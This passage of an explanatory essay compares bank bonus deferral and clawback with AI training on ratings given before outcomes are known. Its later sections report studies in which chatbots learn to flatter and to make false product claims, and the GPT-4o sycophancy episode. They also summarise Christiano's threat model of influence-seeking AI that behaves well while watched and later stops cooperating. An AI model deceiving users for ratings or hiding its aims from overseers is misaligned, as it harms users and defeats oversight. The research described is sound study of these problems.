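If the other 20% is treated as the chance that a bank acts against a responsible senior manager once a problem is known, and 70% of problems are discovered within four years, the chance that a failure costs the manager some deferred pay is roughly 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. Discovering every problem in time would raise that chance only to 20%, while keeping the four-year period and acting twice as often would raise it to 28%. The 20% is a crude proxy, and the calculation ignores both clawback and problems for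 which the bank punished no one. Still, banks seem to have more room to improve by acting more often than by deferring pay for longer.

The 2025 reform addressed this by requiring banks to consider cutting the pay of people who could reasonably be held responsible because of their role or seniority. Some respondents asked what "reasonable" meant, and how to treat a manager when the loss came partly from market turmoil or a political shock. The PRA declined to set a threshold or add guidance because banks differ too much. Since the rule only requires banks to consider a cut, a bank can comply and still decide against one. If the rule works, the 80% figure should fall, but the PRA would have to repeat its analysis and publish the result for anyone to know.

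### Bonuses that a new employer buys out

Deferred pay usually lapses when someone resigns to join a competitor, and the competitor often replaces it with a payment called a buy-out. Without further rules, a banker who expected trouble could change jobs and swap a bonus that the old bank might cancel for one that it could not cancel.

Since January 2017, British rules have closed much of this gap. Suppose the banker who approved the property loan in 2026 leaves in April 2028, when £150,000 of the bonus has yet to vest. The old bank cancels the £150,000 and states the amount in writing. The new bank may replace no more than that, and must keep the replacement at risk for at least as long as the original. If the old bank learns in May 2029 that the banker ignored warnings about the borrower, it works out how much it would have taken away and notifies the new bank. The new bank must then cut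 the replacement accordingly.

The old bank has to do a lot under this procedure and gains nothing from it. It cancelled the £150,000 long ago, and any saving goes to the new employer, a competitor. It has to hear the former employee's side first, and the employee can sue if the process is unfair and causes a loss. The new bank also has reason to resist, because it has just recruited the person. Mondaq reports that the new bank can ask the PRA for a waiver if it thinks the old bank's decision is unreasonable, though the PRA expected few such requests.

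Changing jobs also removes one of the grounds for cutting a banker's deferred pay. The old bank can have a buy-out cut for misbehaviour, material error or a failure of risk management, but not for a downturn in its own results. If a fall in property prices causes heavy losses in the division through nobody's fault, a banker who stayed should lose unvested pay, while one who had already left keeps the buy-out that replaced it.

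The PRA exempted small banks from the buy-out rules in 2023, and the FCA did the same for about 150 firms in 2025. The FCA admitted that a material risk taker could move to one of these banks and immediately receive money that would otherwise have vested over years. It judged the risk low, partly because small banks rarely offer buy-outs and partly because deferral should already have made the person careful by the time of the award. The second reason is weak because deferral won't make people careful if they plan to avoid it by moving to a small bank.

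Employers outside banking are not bound by these rules. A hedge fund or technology company that hires the banker can pay the £150,000 in cash on the first day. The old bank can still try to claw back the £350,000 that had already been paid or had vested, until March 2034, but it cannot claw back the money paid by the new employer.

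## Whether longer deferral makes banks safer

Long deferral is meant to discourage bankers from taking risks by keeping their pay at risk for longer. But shareholders set bankers' contracts through the board, and if they wanted risky behaviour before a deferral rule, they will still want it afterwards. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models how shareholders would rewrite the contracts, and finds that a moderate deferral rule can make a bank safer, while a very long one makes it riskier. Most of the evidence from real banks is about how pay changed, and much less is about risk.

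### Why shareholders want too little care

In the model, a bank manager decides once, at the start, how much effort to put into managing risk. Nobody else can see this effort, but it lowers the bank's chance of failing in every later year. Until a failure happens, a careful bank and a careless one earn the same income. Each year of survival therefore adds a little evidence that the manager was careful.

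The bank borrows most of its money, and its lenders expect the government to repay them if it fails, so they charge the same low interest rate however risky the bank is. Suppose a bank has £100 million of assets and has borrowed £90 million at 5% to fund them. The expected cost to taxpayers has a present value of about £26 million if the bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and £15 million if the chance is 1%. Halving the risk would save taxpayers about £11 million, but shareholders ignore this saving when they decide how much care to pay for.

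### Deferral as a tax on incentive pay

An invented example shows how a deferral rule changes the shareholders' decision. A banker could earn £1 million elsewhere, so the bank must offer pay that the banker values at £1 million. If the banker makes no effort, the bank has a 2% chance of failing each year. The banker can reduce this chance in steps of 0.1 percentage points. The banker would pay £1,000 to avoid the effort of the first step, £2,000 to avoid that of the second, £3,000 to avoid that of the third, and so on.

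Suppose the bank pays the whole amount as a bonus after three years, provided the bank survives. Each step raises the expected bonus by about 0.3%, or £3,000, so the banker takes three steps. With a five-year wait, each step is worth £5,000 and the banker takes five. By paying later, the bank can get the banker to take more care without making the job more attractive.

The banker, though, wants 5% more for each year of waiting, so pay that the banker values at £1 million costs the bank £1.158 million if it is deferred for three years and £1.276 million if it is deferred for five. Shareholders value the first six steps at £80,000, £70,000, £60,000, £57,000, £56,000 and £50,000. Without a rule, they stop at three steps, because the fourth is worth £57,000 to them but would add almost £58,000 to the cost of pay.

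Now a regulator requires every bonus to wait at least five years. If shareholders still want only three steps, they can defer £600,000 of the pay and give the other £400,000 immediately as salary. This costs about £8,100 more than the old contract. Five steps cost the same as before, because the bank would have waited five years anyway. Each step now adds about £55,300 to the cost of pay, so the fourth and fifth become worth buying.

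A 15-year rule has the opposite effect. The extra cost is about £22,000 for one step of care, £58,000 for three and £83,000 for five, because more care requires a bigger bonus, which costs more to delay. Shareholders would pay for only one step and give most of the £1 million as salary.

| Minimum deferral | Steps the shareholders pay for | Bank's yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (the bank chooses 3 years) | 3 | 1.7% |
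| 4 years | 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 5 | 1.5% |
| 7 years | 3 | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 2 | 1.8% |
| 15 years | 1 | 1.9% |

Real banks may have quite different turning points, but Hoffmann and colleagues prove that the general pattern holds whenever the banker's outside offer determines the value of the pay. As the minimum deferral period grows beyond what the bank would have chosen, the banker's care first rises and later falls, almost to zero if the period is long enough.

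The result is less reliable for bankers without good alternatives. Their incentive pay is already worth more than they could earn elsewhere, so shareholders can get more care by making the bonus bigger instead of paying it later. A deferral rule may then raise what shareholders must pay for any given level of care. In one set of examples, a slightly longer deferral period increases care if the gap between the failure rates of careful and careless banks widens over time, has no effect if the gap stays constant, and reduces care if it narrows. Risks that surface slowly seem closest to the widening gap, which favours deferral, but a regulator would have to know whether this holds for each kind of job.

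Adding clawback of bonuses changes nothing in this model, because shareholders already make every bonus depend on the bank's survival. Clawback of salaries would make a difference, because the bank in the five-year example could no longer settle for three steps by paying the banker £400,000 to keep whatever happens. Hoffmann and colleagues note that British regulators considered extending clawback to fixed pay because they were concerned that banks were writing contracts to get around the rules.

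### Why capital requirements come first

Deferral rules change pay contracts but not the risks shareholders want the bank to take. A capital requirement gives shareholders more reason to want a safer bank, because they must fund more of it themselves. If they had to provide £30 million of the £100 million bank's funding instead of £10 million, halving the risk of failure would save taxpayers about £8 million instead of £11 million, because shareholders would bear more of the loss.

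In a shorter account of their work, Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators regulate pay only if something limits how far they can raise capital requirements. They add that shareholders know much more than regulators about which contracts make their own staff careful. In the full model, deferral alone can achieve the best attainable result only if the capital requirement is fairly high. If it is lower, regulators need longer deferral and may also need clawback of salaries.

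This argument applies most clearly to risks that could destroy the bank. Payment protection insurance cost British banks billions in compensation but did not bankrupt them, so taxpayers and the banks' creditors did not pay for it. A higher capital requirement would have given shareholders little extra reason to stop the sales.

In comments on an earlier draft, *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements* (2019), the economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden objects that the model covers bankers' effort but not their choice between safe and risky investments, which concerns regulators most. He also notes that the results depend on the manager's impatience, which only the manager may know. If managers were as patient as shareholders, the timing of bonuses would not matter, but bailouts would still encourage risk.

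The published version responds that dislike of risk would make waiting a burden even for patient managers, and that similar forces would apply if managers chose risk and effort separately. It does not fully model either case. It also assumes that survival eventually distinguishes good managers from bad ones, which need not be true of a manager who sells disaster insurance for a year and then stops.

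### What banks did when deferral became longer

The 2016 British rule change let researchers test whether banks pay staff extra for longer deferral. The minimum deferral period rose from three years to five or seven for some senior staff but stayed at three for their colleagues. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) used confidential pay data that six large British banks sent to the regulator between 2014 and 2019. The banks did not name individuals, so Sakalauskaite and Harris matched people from year to year by job title, department, location and other details. For the deferral test, they could follow 778 people at five of the banks from 2014 to 2017.

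| Change from 2015 to 2016 | 298 people with longer deferral | 480 people without |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in total pay | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Average growth in fixed pay | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Share of bonus deferred beyond the legal minimum | Fell from 4.7% to 2.2% | Fell from 4.5% to 3.5% |

Total pay grew about two percentage points faster for people whose deferral became longer. Sakalauskaite and Harris estimate that, at a 4% discount rate, moving from three years to seven reduces the value of a half-deferred bonus by about 1.75%. The affected staff earned roughly as much in bonuses as in fixed pay, so that loss is less than 1% of their total pay. The rest of the extra pay growth might compensate them for the greater risk of losing the bonus, or it might have nothing to do with deferral.

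Promotions could also explain the faster pay growth, because the data did not show who had been promoted. So could the Senior Managers Regime, which gave the most senior people new personal responsibilities in the same year. Staff who moved to five-year deferral were not subject to the regime, and their pay also rose more than that of unaffected staff. But when Sakalauskaite and Harris checked whether this group's pay growth was unusual in 2016 compared with 2015 and 2017, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that banks raised pay to compensate staff for longer deferral is at most suggestive.

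Banks also offset part of the rule by cutting voluntary deferral, so affected staff had a smaller share of their bonuses held back, but for longer. The reduction was small because few bonuses had been deferred much beyond the minimum. The ratio of bonus to fixed pay fell by about the same amount in both groups, so there was no clear sign that banks moved affected staff from bonuses to salary.

### Whether deferral reduced risk

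Sakalauskaite and Harris did not measure risk, and Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2016) measured it only in simulations. Their paper, *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers’ Risk-Taking*, models a bonus as a share of profits in a good period and nothing in a bad one, so the banker cannot lose money on it. If a bank earns £100 million one year and loses £80 million the next, a banker paid 1% of each year's profit receives £1 million, while one paid 1% of the two-year total receives £200,000.

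The longer deferral period makes gambling less attractive, but a banker who does not mind risk still prefers more of it because the bonus cannot fall below zero. If reducing risk also takes any trouble or expense, the banker will leave it where it is.

Jokivuolle and colleagues applied this model to 85 American banks, using their chief executives' pay from 2004 to 2006. They assumed each chief executive had already chosen the level of risk that suited them, and estimated from this how hard that level would be to change. In their main simulations, calculating bonuses over two or five years instead of one did not make profits steadier. In a separate version, each bank had a 10% chance of a sudden large loss every year, and the chief executive chose how large it could be. Deferral did not reduce these losses either.

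Deferral made some simulated chief executives who disliked risk more cautious, but only if cutting risk cost them little or nothing. Jokivuolle and colleagues think the true cost is high at most banks, but they infer this from their own assumption and have no direct measure of it.

These simulations also test something slightly different from British deferral. They lengthen the period over which a bank adds up profits before calculating the bonus, while a British bank usually calculates a bonus on one year's results and then holds part of it back. The simulations include no misconduct or hidden losses that would trigger malus. They give good reason to doubt that deferral reduces ordinary risk-taking, but little evidence about harms that take years to surface. In the model in Leisen's *Does bonus deferral reduce risk-taking?*, introducing deferral increases ordinary risk-taking whenever the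 value of the assets is very high or very low.

The best-known study of real British banks, Kleymenova and Tuna's *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), gives a more favourable result. It examined the Remuneration Code that Britain introduced in 2010 and measured systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads from one firm through the financial system or from the system to the firm. This risk rose after 2010 at both banks and other British companies, but less at banks, as the regulators had intended. More British bank chief executives also left without being forced out.

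*Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kleymenova and Tuna's result disappears when the comparison is with banks in the EU or the United States. This does not prove that the code failed, because EU banks had to adopt similar pay rules at about the same time. But it is now harder to rule out other explanations for the slower rise in risk, such as stricter bank regulation worldwide.

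Even if the code did work, deferral may not be the reason. The code also required banks to pay at least half of each bonus in shares or similar instruments. An earlier draft of the study, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, found that firms deferred more of their bonuses but made the deferred part less sensitive to performance. Hoffmann and colleagues warn about this kind of adjustment, because a deferred bonus gives little reason to be careful if it pays out almost regardless of results.

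Laboratory experiments can separate malus from the other rules. Sakalauskaite and Harris report that Harris, Tanaka and Soane (2020), working with the Bank of England, found that malus could curb incentives to take excessive risks. However, the threat of losing money does not always make people cautious. In *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, 153 students took more risk under a scheme with widely varying bonuses that could become negative. We can't learn from either experiment whether deferring bonuses for seven years works better than deferring them for four, because researchers can't make participants wait that long for their money.

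The best support for longer deferral comes from comparisons between American firms. De Angelis and colleagues cite Kolasinski and Yang (2018), who found that financial firms whose chief executives could cash out shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and a greater risk of distress in the 2008 crisis. They also cite Bennett and colleagues (2021), who found more tail risk at banks that based pay more on short-term performance. But firms that wanted to take risks may have chosen short-term pay to encourage it, so requiring them to defer pay might not have changed how much risk they wanted.

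### Bonus caps are a separate question

A bonus cap limits the size of a bonus relative to fixed pay. From 2014, EU law capped bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. Britain lifted the cap in October 2023. Regulators and researchers often discuss caps and deferral together, but evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

In the main simulations by Jokivuolle and colleagues, capping bonuses at 100% of salary made profits 13% less volatile on average, but had almost no effect at the riskiest banks. A later version of their work, *Bonus caps and bankers’ risk-taking*, allows banks to respond by making bonuses depend more strongly on profit. The cap then has a negligible effect on the median bank. In the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, a cap makes banks less safe because it limits the large bonuses that shareholders would need to pay to get greater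 care.

De Angelis and colleagues studied what happened after Britain lifted the cap, comparing British banks with EU banks still under it. They used the price of insurance against default for 16 British and 44 EU banks, share prices for six British and 27 EU banks, and pay reports for eight British and 34 EU banks. The risk data covered 2021 to 2025.

The study found no significant rise in tail risk or in the cost of insuring against default, but British banks borrowed more and their share prices became more sensitive to the whole market. Total pay for their top managers rose by about 19% relative to pay at EU banks, with variable pay up 32% and fixed pay down 15%. The British banks' market values did not improve, perhaps because competition for staff had raised their costs.

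Two years is too short to be confident about tail risk. De Angelis and colleagues note weak signs that the cost of insuring British banks against default began to rise in early 2025. The share-price evidence also comes entirely from a few British banks, and the government first announced the change during the market turmoil of September 2022.

Bonus caps affect deferral indirectly, because they change how much pay is available to defer. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when someone's bonus exceeded 175% of fixed pay, close to the 200% limit, their fixed pay grew about 5% more the next year than that of colleagues with smaller bonuses, while their total pay did not change significantly. Only about 4% of the staff in the data were this close to the limit, but for them the cap shifted pay from bonuses to fixed pay, which malus and clawback can't reach, and lifting the cap reversed that shift.

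### Seven years or four

Longer deferral does not seem very expensive. If the 2016 rule caused the whole two-point difference in pay growth, it would cost about £20,000 a year for each affected person. That is roughly £12 million a year for all 607 people in the 2016 data whose deferral became longer, including those whom Sakalauskaite and Harris could not follow for four years. The longer periods would then pay for themselves if, about every 260 years, they prevented one scandal that cost as much as Lloyds's £3.2 billion provision for payment protection insurance. The estimate does not cover every affected employee, but even a cost several times higher would be small compared with the cost of such a scandal.

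Whether longer deferral would prevent any such scandal is much less certain. A longer deferral period keeps malus available for some of the 30% of problems that take more than four years to surface, but nobody has shown that bankers with seven years of deferral behave better than bankers with four.

The model gives some support to a shorter deferral period for risks that could destroy a bank. Before 2016, British rules required three to five years and most banks chose three, so shareholders would probably have chosen three years or less without a rule. The model's support for deferral is strongest when a rule goes only slightly beyond what shareholders would choose, as four years does. Seven years is more than twice as long as three. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that a rise in up-front wages after a rule takes effect is a warning sign that the rule has gone too far. Fixed pay did rise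 faster for the affected staff in 2016, although promotions or the Senior Managers Regime could also explain that.

Some arguments for the 2025 cut to four years have little to do with safety. According to ISS's *October 2025 UK bankers remuneration rules update* (2025), the cut was meant to make London more competitive, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had called Britain an international outlier on deferral.

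The risk of losing staff to other employers is a weaker argument against deferral than it seems. In the model, moderate deferral works most reliably for people with lucrative offers elsewhere, because the bank has to match those offers and can get more care only by paying later. A trader who could join a hedge fund fits this description better than a retail-banking executive whose alternatives are mostly other regulated banks. A deferral rule also makes jobs at those other banks less attractive, which weakens the executive's bargaining position. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore argue against a single deferral period for everyone, the approach Britain adopted in 2025.

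## AI training that rewards an answer before its consequences are known

British banks must spread a large bonus over at least four years, while a company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings usually waits only until the end of the conversation to collect them. If the chatbot gives bad advice that takes a week to go wrong, the rating cannot reflect the harm, because the person has not yet acted on the advice. Training on a good rating makes the chatbot more likely to give similar answers in future, even though it earns no money from the rating.

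### How ratings change a model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by calculating how likely each possible next word is and choosing one. It can therefore answer the same question in many ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes some of these answers more likely and others less likely.

In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar loop for ChatGPT, with scores based on several criteria, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

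Developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training worked perfectly, it would end with

*new odds of an answer = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ β)*,

where β is the strength of this penalty. Suppose a shopping chatbot exaggerates in 10% of its answers, customers rate exaggerated answers half a point higher than accurate ones, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of exaggeration by about 12, which raises it from 10% of answers to 58%. If customers instead gave their ratings after using the product, and marked exaggerated answers half a point lower, exaggeration would fall to about 1%.

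Nobody in this example wants to mislead customers, and the chatbot needs no information about when customers will discover a false answer. Selection acts on the chatbot's answers as it does on a bank's staff. A rude or irrelevant answer loses points immediately, but a plausible false claim loses none until someone checks it.

Some raters judge other people's conversations and never act on the advice, so asking them a week later would achieve nothing unless they also learned what had happened. Developers can replace human raters with an AI system, which is much cheaper, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, warns that the AI judge's biases can distort training. An AI judge that sees only the conversation also can't take into account what happened afterwards, just like a person who rates it on the spot.

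In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, though it had made several other changes at the same time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

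Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because a small user trial had gone well. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to miss the same harms as the training had. The flattery was obvious enough to be noticed quickly anyway, but bad advice about a pension might not have been.

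### A television without 8K

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters learn the outcome before rating an answer. In their main setting, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. In one case, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three has. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them had it, while one trained on ratings given after the outcome said that none did.

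The study scores each decision by its true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if they buy a product without the required feature, and 1 if they buy the cheapest product that has it. Buying a more expensive product with the feature scores less than 1.

A customer who rates the chatbot before the television arrives has to guess this score. Liang and colleagues call the guess the foresight value:

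*foresight value = average utility over what the customer believes after the conversation*

*hindsight value = average utility over what a separate model of the world predicts*

In their notation, the foresight value is E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)] with *s* drawn from *b*(*s* | *z*), and the hindsight value is the same average with *s* drawn from *P*(*s* | *w*). Here *s* is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and *z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *EU* is the utility the customer can expect in that state, *b* is the customer's belief, and *w* is the world model's information. The chatbot's words affect *z*, so they can raise the foresight value without improving the purchase, but they do not affect *w* if the developers keep the conversation out of *w*.

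Suppose the false answer makes the customer 95% sure that the cheaper of the two recommended televisions has 8K, and the customer buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, and the hindsight value is −1. After the true answer, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Immediate feedback therefore favours the false answer, while feedback given after the consequences are known, called hindsight feedback, favours the true one. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this account of immediate feedback. It argues that people judge an unfinished course of action by imagining how it will probably turn out.

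Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes, because letting thousands of real customers buy the wrong television would be expensive and unfair. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and was told whether the product had the required feature. It then compared that shop's service with another's. In a separate check, its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios.

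The simulation does not need to be very accurate, because the chatbot cannot improve its rating by influencing the simulator's mistakes. With one small chatbot, training on immediate feedback produced an average true utility of −0.71, so most customers got a product that failed their requirement. Training on simulated outcomes raised the average to 0.18, or to 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model did the simulating less accurately. But a simulator can only reveal harms it can predict. If it has no information about a television's tendency to fail in its third year, a rating based on its predictions will miss that failure.

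Simulated hindsight also covers only a limited period. Liang and colleagues prove that as the simulation looks further ahead, ratings approach those of someone who could see every consequence. The remaining gap, as a share of the most that could be at stake, is at most γ^(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of steps the simulation covers and γ is how much the customer values each step compared with the one before. This limit is lower for customers who care less about the distant future. If each step is a month and the customer values each month 1% less than the previous one, a one-year simulation could miss up to 88% of that maximum, and a seven-year simulation up to 43%.

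### Two ratings from each shopper

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

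| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers, just as investors cannot tell a skilled manager from a mimic by comparing their returns. People who gave higher first ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback also tended to make better purchases, but there was no significant link for the other chatbot. Training on immediate ratings seems to have made those ratings a less useful guide to quality.

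The human study did not test the chatbot before either kind of training, so the 64% does not show how much harm the immediate feedback did. A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), helps fill this gap by comparing small models before and after training on immediate satisfaction, using 3,600 shopping scenarios. When the chatbot had no information about the feature the customer wanted, the share of cases in which it claimed the cheapest product had that feature rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

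The training did not seem to confuse the chatbot about the facts. Liang and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the products, and measured its beliefs by the probability it assigned to each answer. After training, its claims to customers matched these beliefs much less closely. That is evidence of indifference to the truth, but not of deliberate timing, because the chatbot in these experiments had no control over when the customer would discover the problem.

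The results come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, which are far less capable than current ones. The tasks were also unusually simple. Participants made pretend purchases of products that either had the feature or did not, and they found out which during a study that typically took five minutes. The two other settings, restaurant recommendations and course advice, were built the same way. The study therefore shows what can happen when ratings come before outcomes, but not how often this causes current chatbots to mislead people.

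Hindsight did not prevent every failure. A simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. Nobody told the customer about the cheaper one, so learning the outcome would not have lowered the rating. Waiting longer to give the rating would not have led to a penalty, just as a longer clawback period would not penalize a cut in research spending that no clawback covers.

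### Evidence from newer chatbots

Newer models learn from much more than ratings, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role in training. They used automated tools to search conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

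In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In a few, users had already acted. Conversations in which they regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted were rated much lower than average, but those in which they had adopted false beliefs, mostly with no sign of noticing, were rated above average.

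A rating window that closes before some harms surface would produce this pattern, because users gave low ratings only when they had discovered the harm before rating. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Sending a message that ruins a relationship is a different experience from believing in a conspiracy, and someone might rate the second highly for reasons unrelated to timing.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would pass on these preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out the problem. Choosing the reward model's highest-scoring answers did not make the harmful kind much more or less common. So a company can build a reward model that is less biased than users' raw ratings, although this one did not reliably discourage the harm.

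The most direct test of delayed ratings on current products is very small. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that worked with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It prompted them to rate a conversation afterwards, and again when an email on a similar subject suggested that they might have acted on the answer. The second rating came 44 hours later on average, and the study collected 71 pairs of ratings.

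Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Others raised their ratings after checking. The overall fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and none of the other four reported measures changed significantly. If the five measures were independent and nothing had really changed, at least one would still reach significance about 23% of the time. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings from real users, but it gives little idea of how much those ratings usually differ from the initial ones.

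Learning more does not always change people's minds much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with an AI system's help and then learned which products had sponsors. In four of the five groups, the share who kept their book fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. They might still have wanted to read the book, whereas a television without 8K had failed a fixed requirement.

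### Feedback that waits longer

Several recent training methods wait for a consequence before scoring an action, but most do not wait long. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), an AI judge reads the user's next message, or the output of a tool the model used, and decides whether it contains a useful hint about how the earlier answer could have been better. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores a recorded action with its immediate result visible. In one example, an agent in a simulated home tries to take an apple from a cabinet, and the result is that it has picked up the apple.

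*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains shopping assistants on real sessions that ended in a purchase, and treats the purchase as reliable evidence that the assistant met the customer's needs. But the customer who believed the false claim about 8K also made a purchase, and a reward given at the sale comes before the customer has received the product.

| Method | What has happened by the time of the feedback |
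|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | The conversation has ended |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | The user has replied, or a tool has returned a result |
| Shopping agents | The customer has paid |
| Liang and colleagues | A simulated customer has learned whether the product meets the requirement |
| *ReLiveGym* | Real events have settled, over days or weeks |

*ReLiveGym* (2026) goes furthest by replaying weeks of real events to an AI agent. After each simulated day, one version of the agent receives a record of its earlier commitments and how they turned out. The agent can consult this record, but the underlying model is not retrained. Because the events have already happened, researchers do not have to wait for them, but a replay also cannot show what a real person would have done after taking the agent's advice.

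When chatbots advise real people, developers could ask users for a second rating weeks later, longer than the wait of about two days in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues. These ratings would be harder to interpret than immediate ones because many users would ignore the request, and those who replied might blame the chatbot for bad luck or credit it for their own good judgement.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company changed how it uses feedback after the GPT-4o update and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. The company also looks at whether people return each week or month. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up rating, but people may keep returning to a chatbot that has misled them if they have not noticed.

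### The banker and the trained model

The banker who approved the property loan knows that clawback ends in March 2034 and keeps the £500,000 if nobody finds the problem by then. The shopping chatbot has no bonus, so it has no use for such a date. Training changes which answers it gives, and the previous version is replaced, so it receives no later reward. Training is more like the bank that dismissed everyone it penalised and was left mostly with bankers whose risks took a long time to surface, though none of them had thought about the clawback window.

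Some remedies for bankers make no sense for a model. A developer that discovers a harm late can retrain the model, which may prevent similar answers but does not compensate the people who followed the old ones. Announcing a larger penalty in advance would not make the model more careful unless the penalty were applied during training. Even then, doubling the penalty for false claims that raters notice would leave the unnoticed ones unpunished.

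Longer windows may be easier to introduce for models than for bankers, because a banker wants extra pay for each year of waiting, while a model needs no compensation for late feedback. The developer, however, has to wait for the information or pay to simulate it, and may have commercial reasons to do neither. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that usage-based pricing and the aim of keeping users reward conversations that feel good now, while companies rarely measure the longer-term results. The developer resembles the bank's shareholders, who also decide how much to spend on care.

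The evidence that timing affects behavior is in one way better for models than for bankers, because nobody can give the same banker two different clawback periods and compare the results. Liang and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same tasks, with the rating given either before or after the outcome, and the copies behaved differently. They did not check whether harms shifted to just after the later rating, which would be the natural next test.

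A model could deliberately time a harm only if it could tell when feedback ends and had some influence over when the harm surfaces. Some current models can recognise when they are being tested, which is part of what they would need. But the experiments with shopping chatbots are not evidence that any model chooses when a harm surfaces.

### Christiano's argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a larger version of this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019), before most of these experiments. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are "easily measured over short time periods". Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants is much harder to learn this way, because nobody can quickly observe whether the help succeeded.

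Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal. Companies and governments would use AI to improve measures such as profit, reported crime and reported life satisfaction, and the measures would gradually stop reflecting what people care about. Police might, for example, reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. People could correct the measures for a while, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for human reasoning to correct.

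The shopping experiments support the first step of this argument but not the last. Customers' satisfaction rose as their purchases got worse, but Liang and colleagues fixed much of the problem by changing when the rating took place. Whether such fixes will stop working as AI systems become more capable is an open question.

The second, more speculative part of the essay considers systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would perform well during training as a way to gain influence, so ratings would favour it as much as a system that simply did what people wanted. It would stop cooperating only when people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. It would time this deliberately, based on how much control people still had rather than a fixed date.

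Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, which makes the outcome more likely. But training changes models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was capable enough to earn good ratings by seeking influence. Christiano still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default. This is a judgement about future AI, and the essay includes no experiment to support it.

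If Christiano is right, later ratings would not solve the problem, because an influence-seeking system would behave well for as long as anyone was rating it. Foster and Young proposed addressing hidden tail risk by inspecting the manager's positions instead of waiting for the returns. The equivalent for AI would be to examine how a model reaches its answers. But Christiano thinks efforts to suppress influence-seeking would work only while the checker understands more than the system does.

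## AI harms that appear only after testing and release

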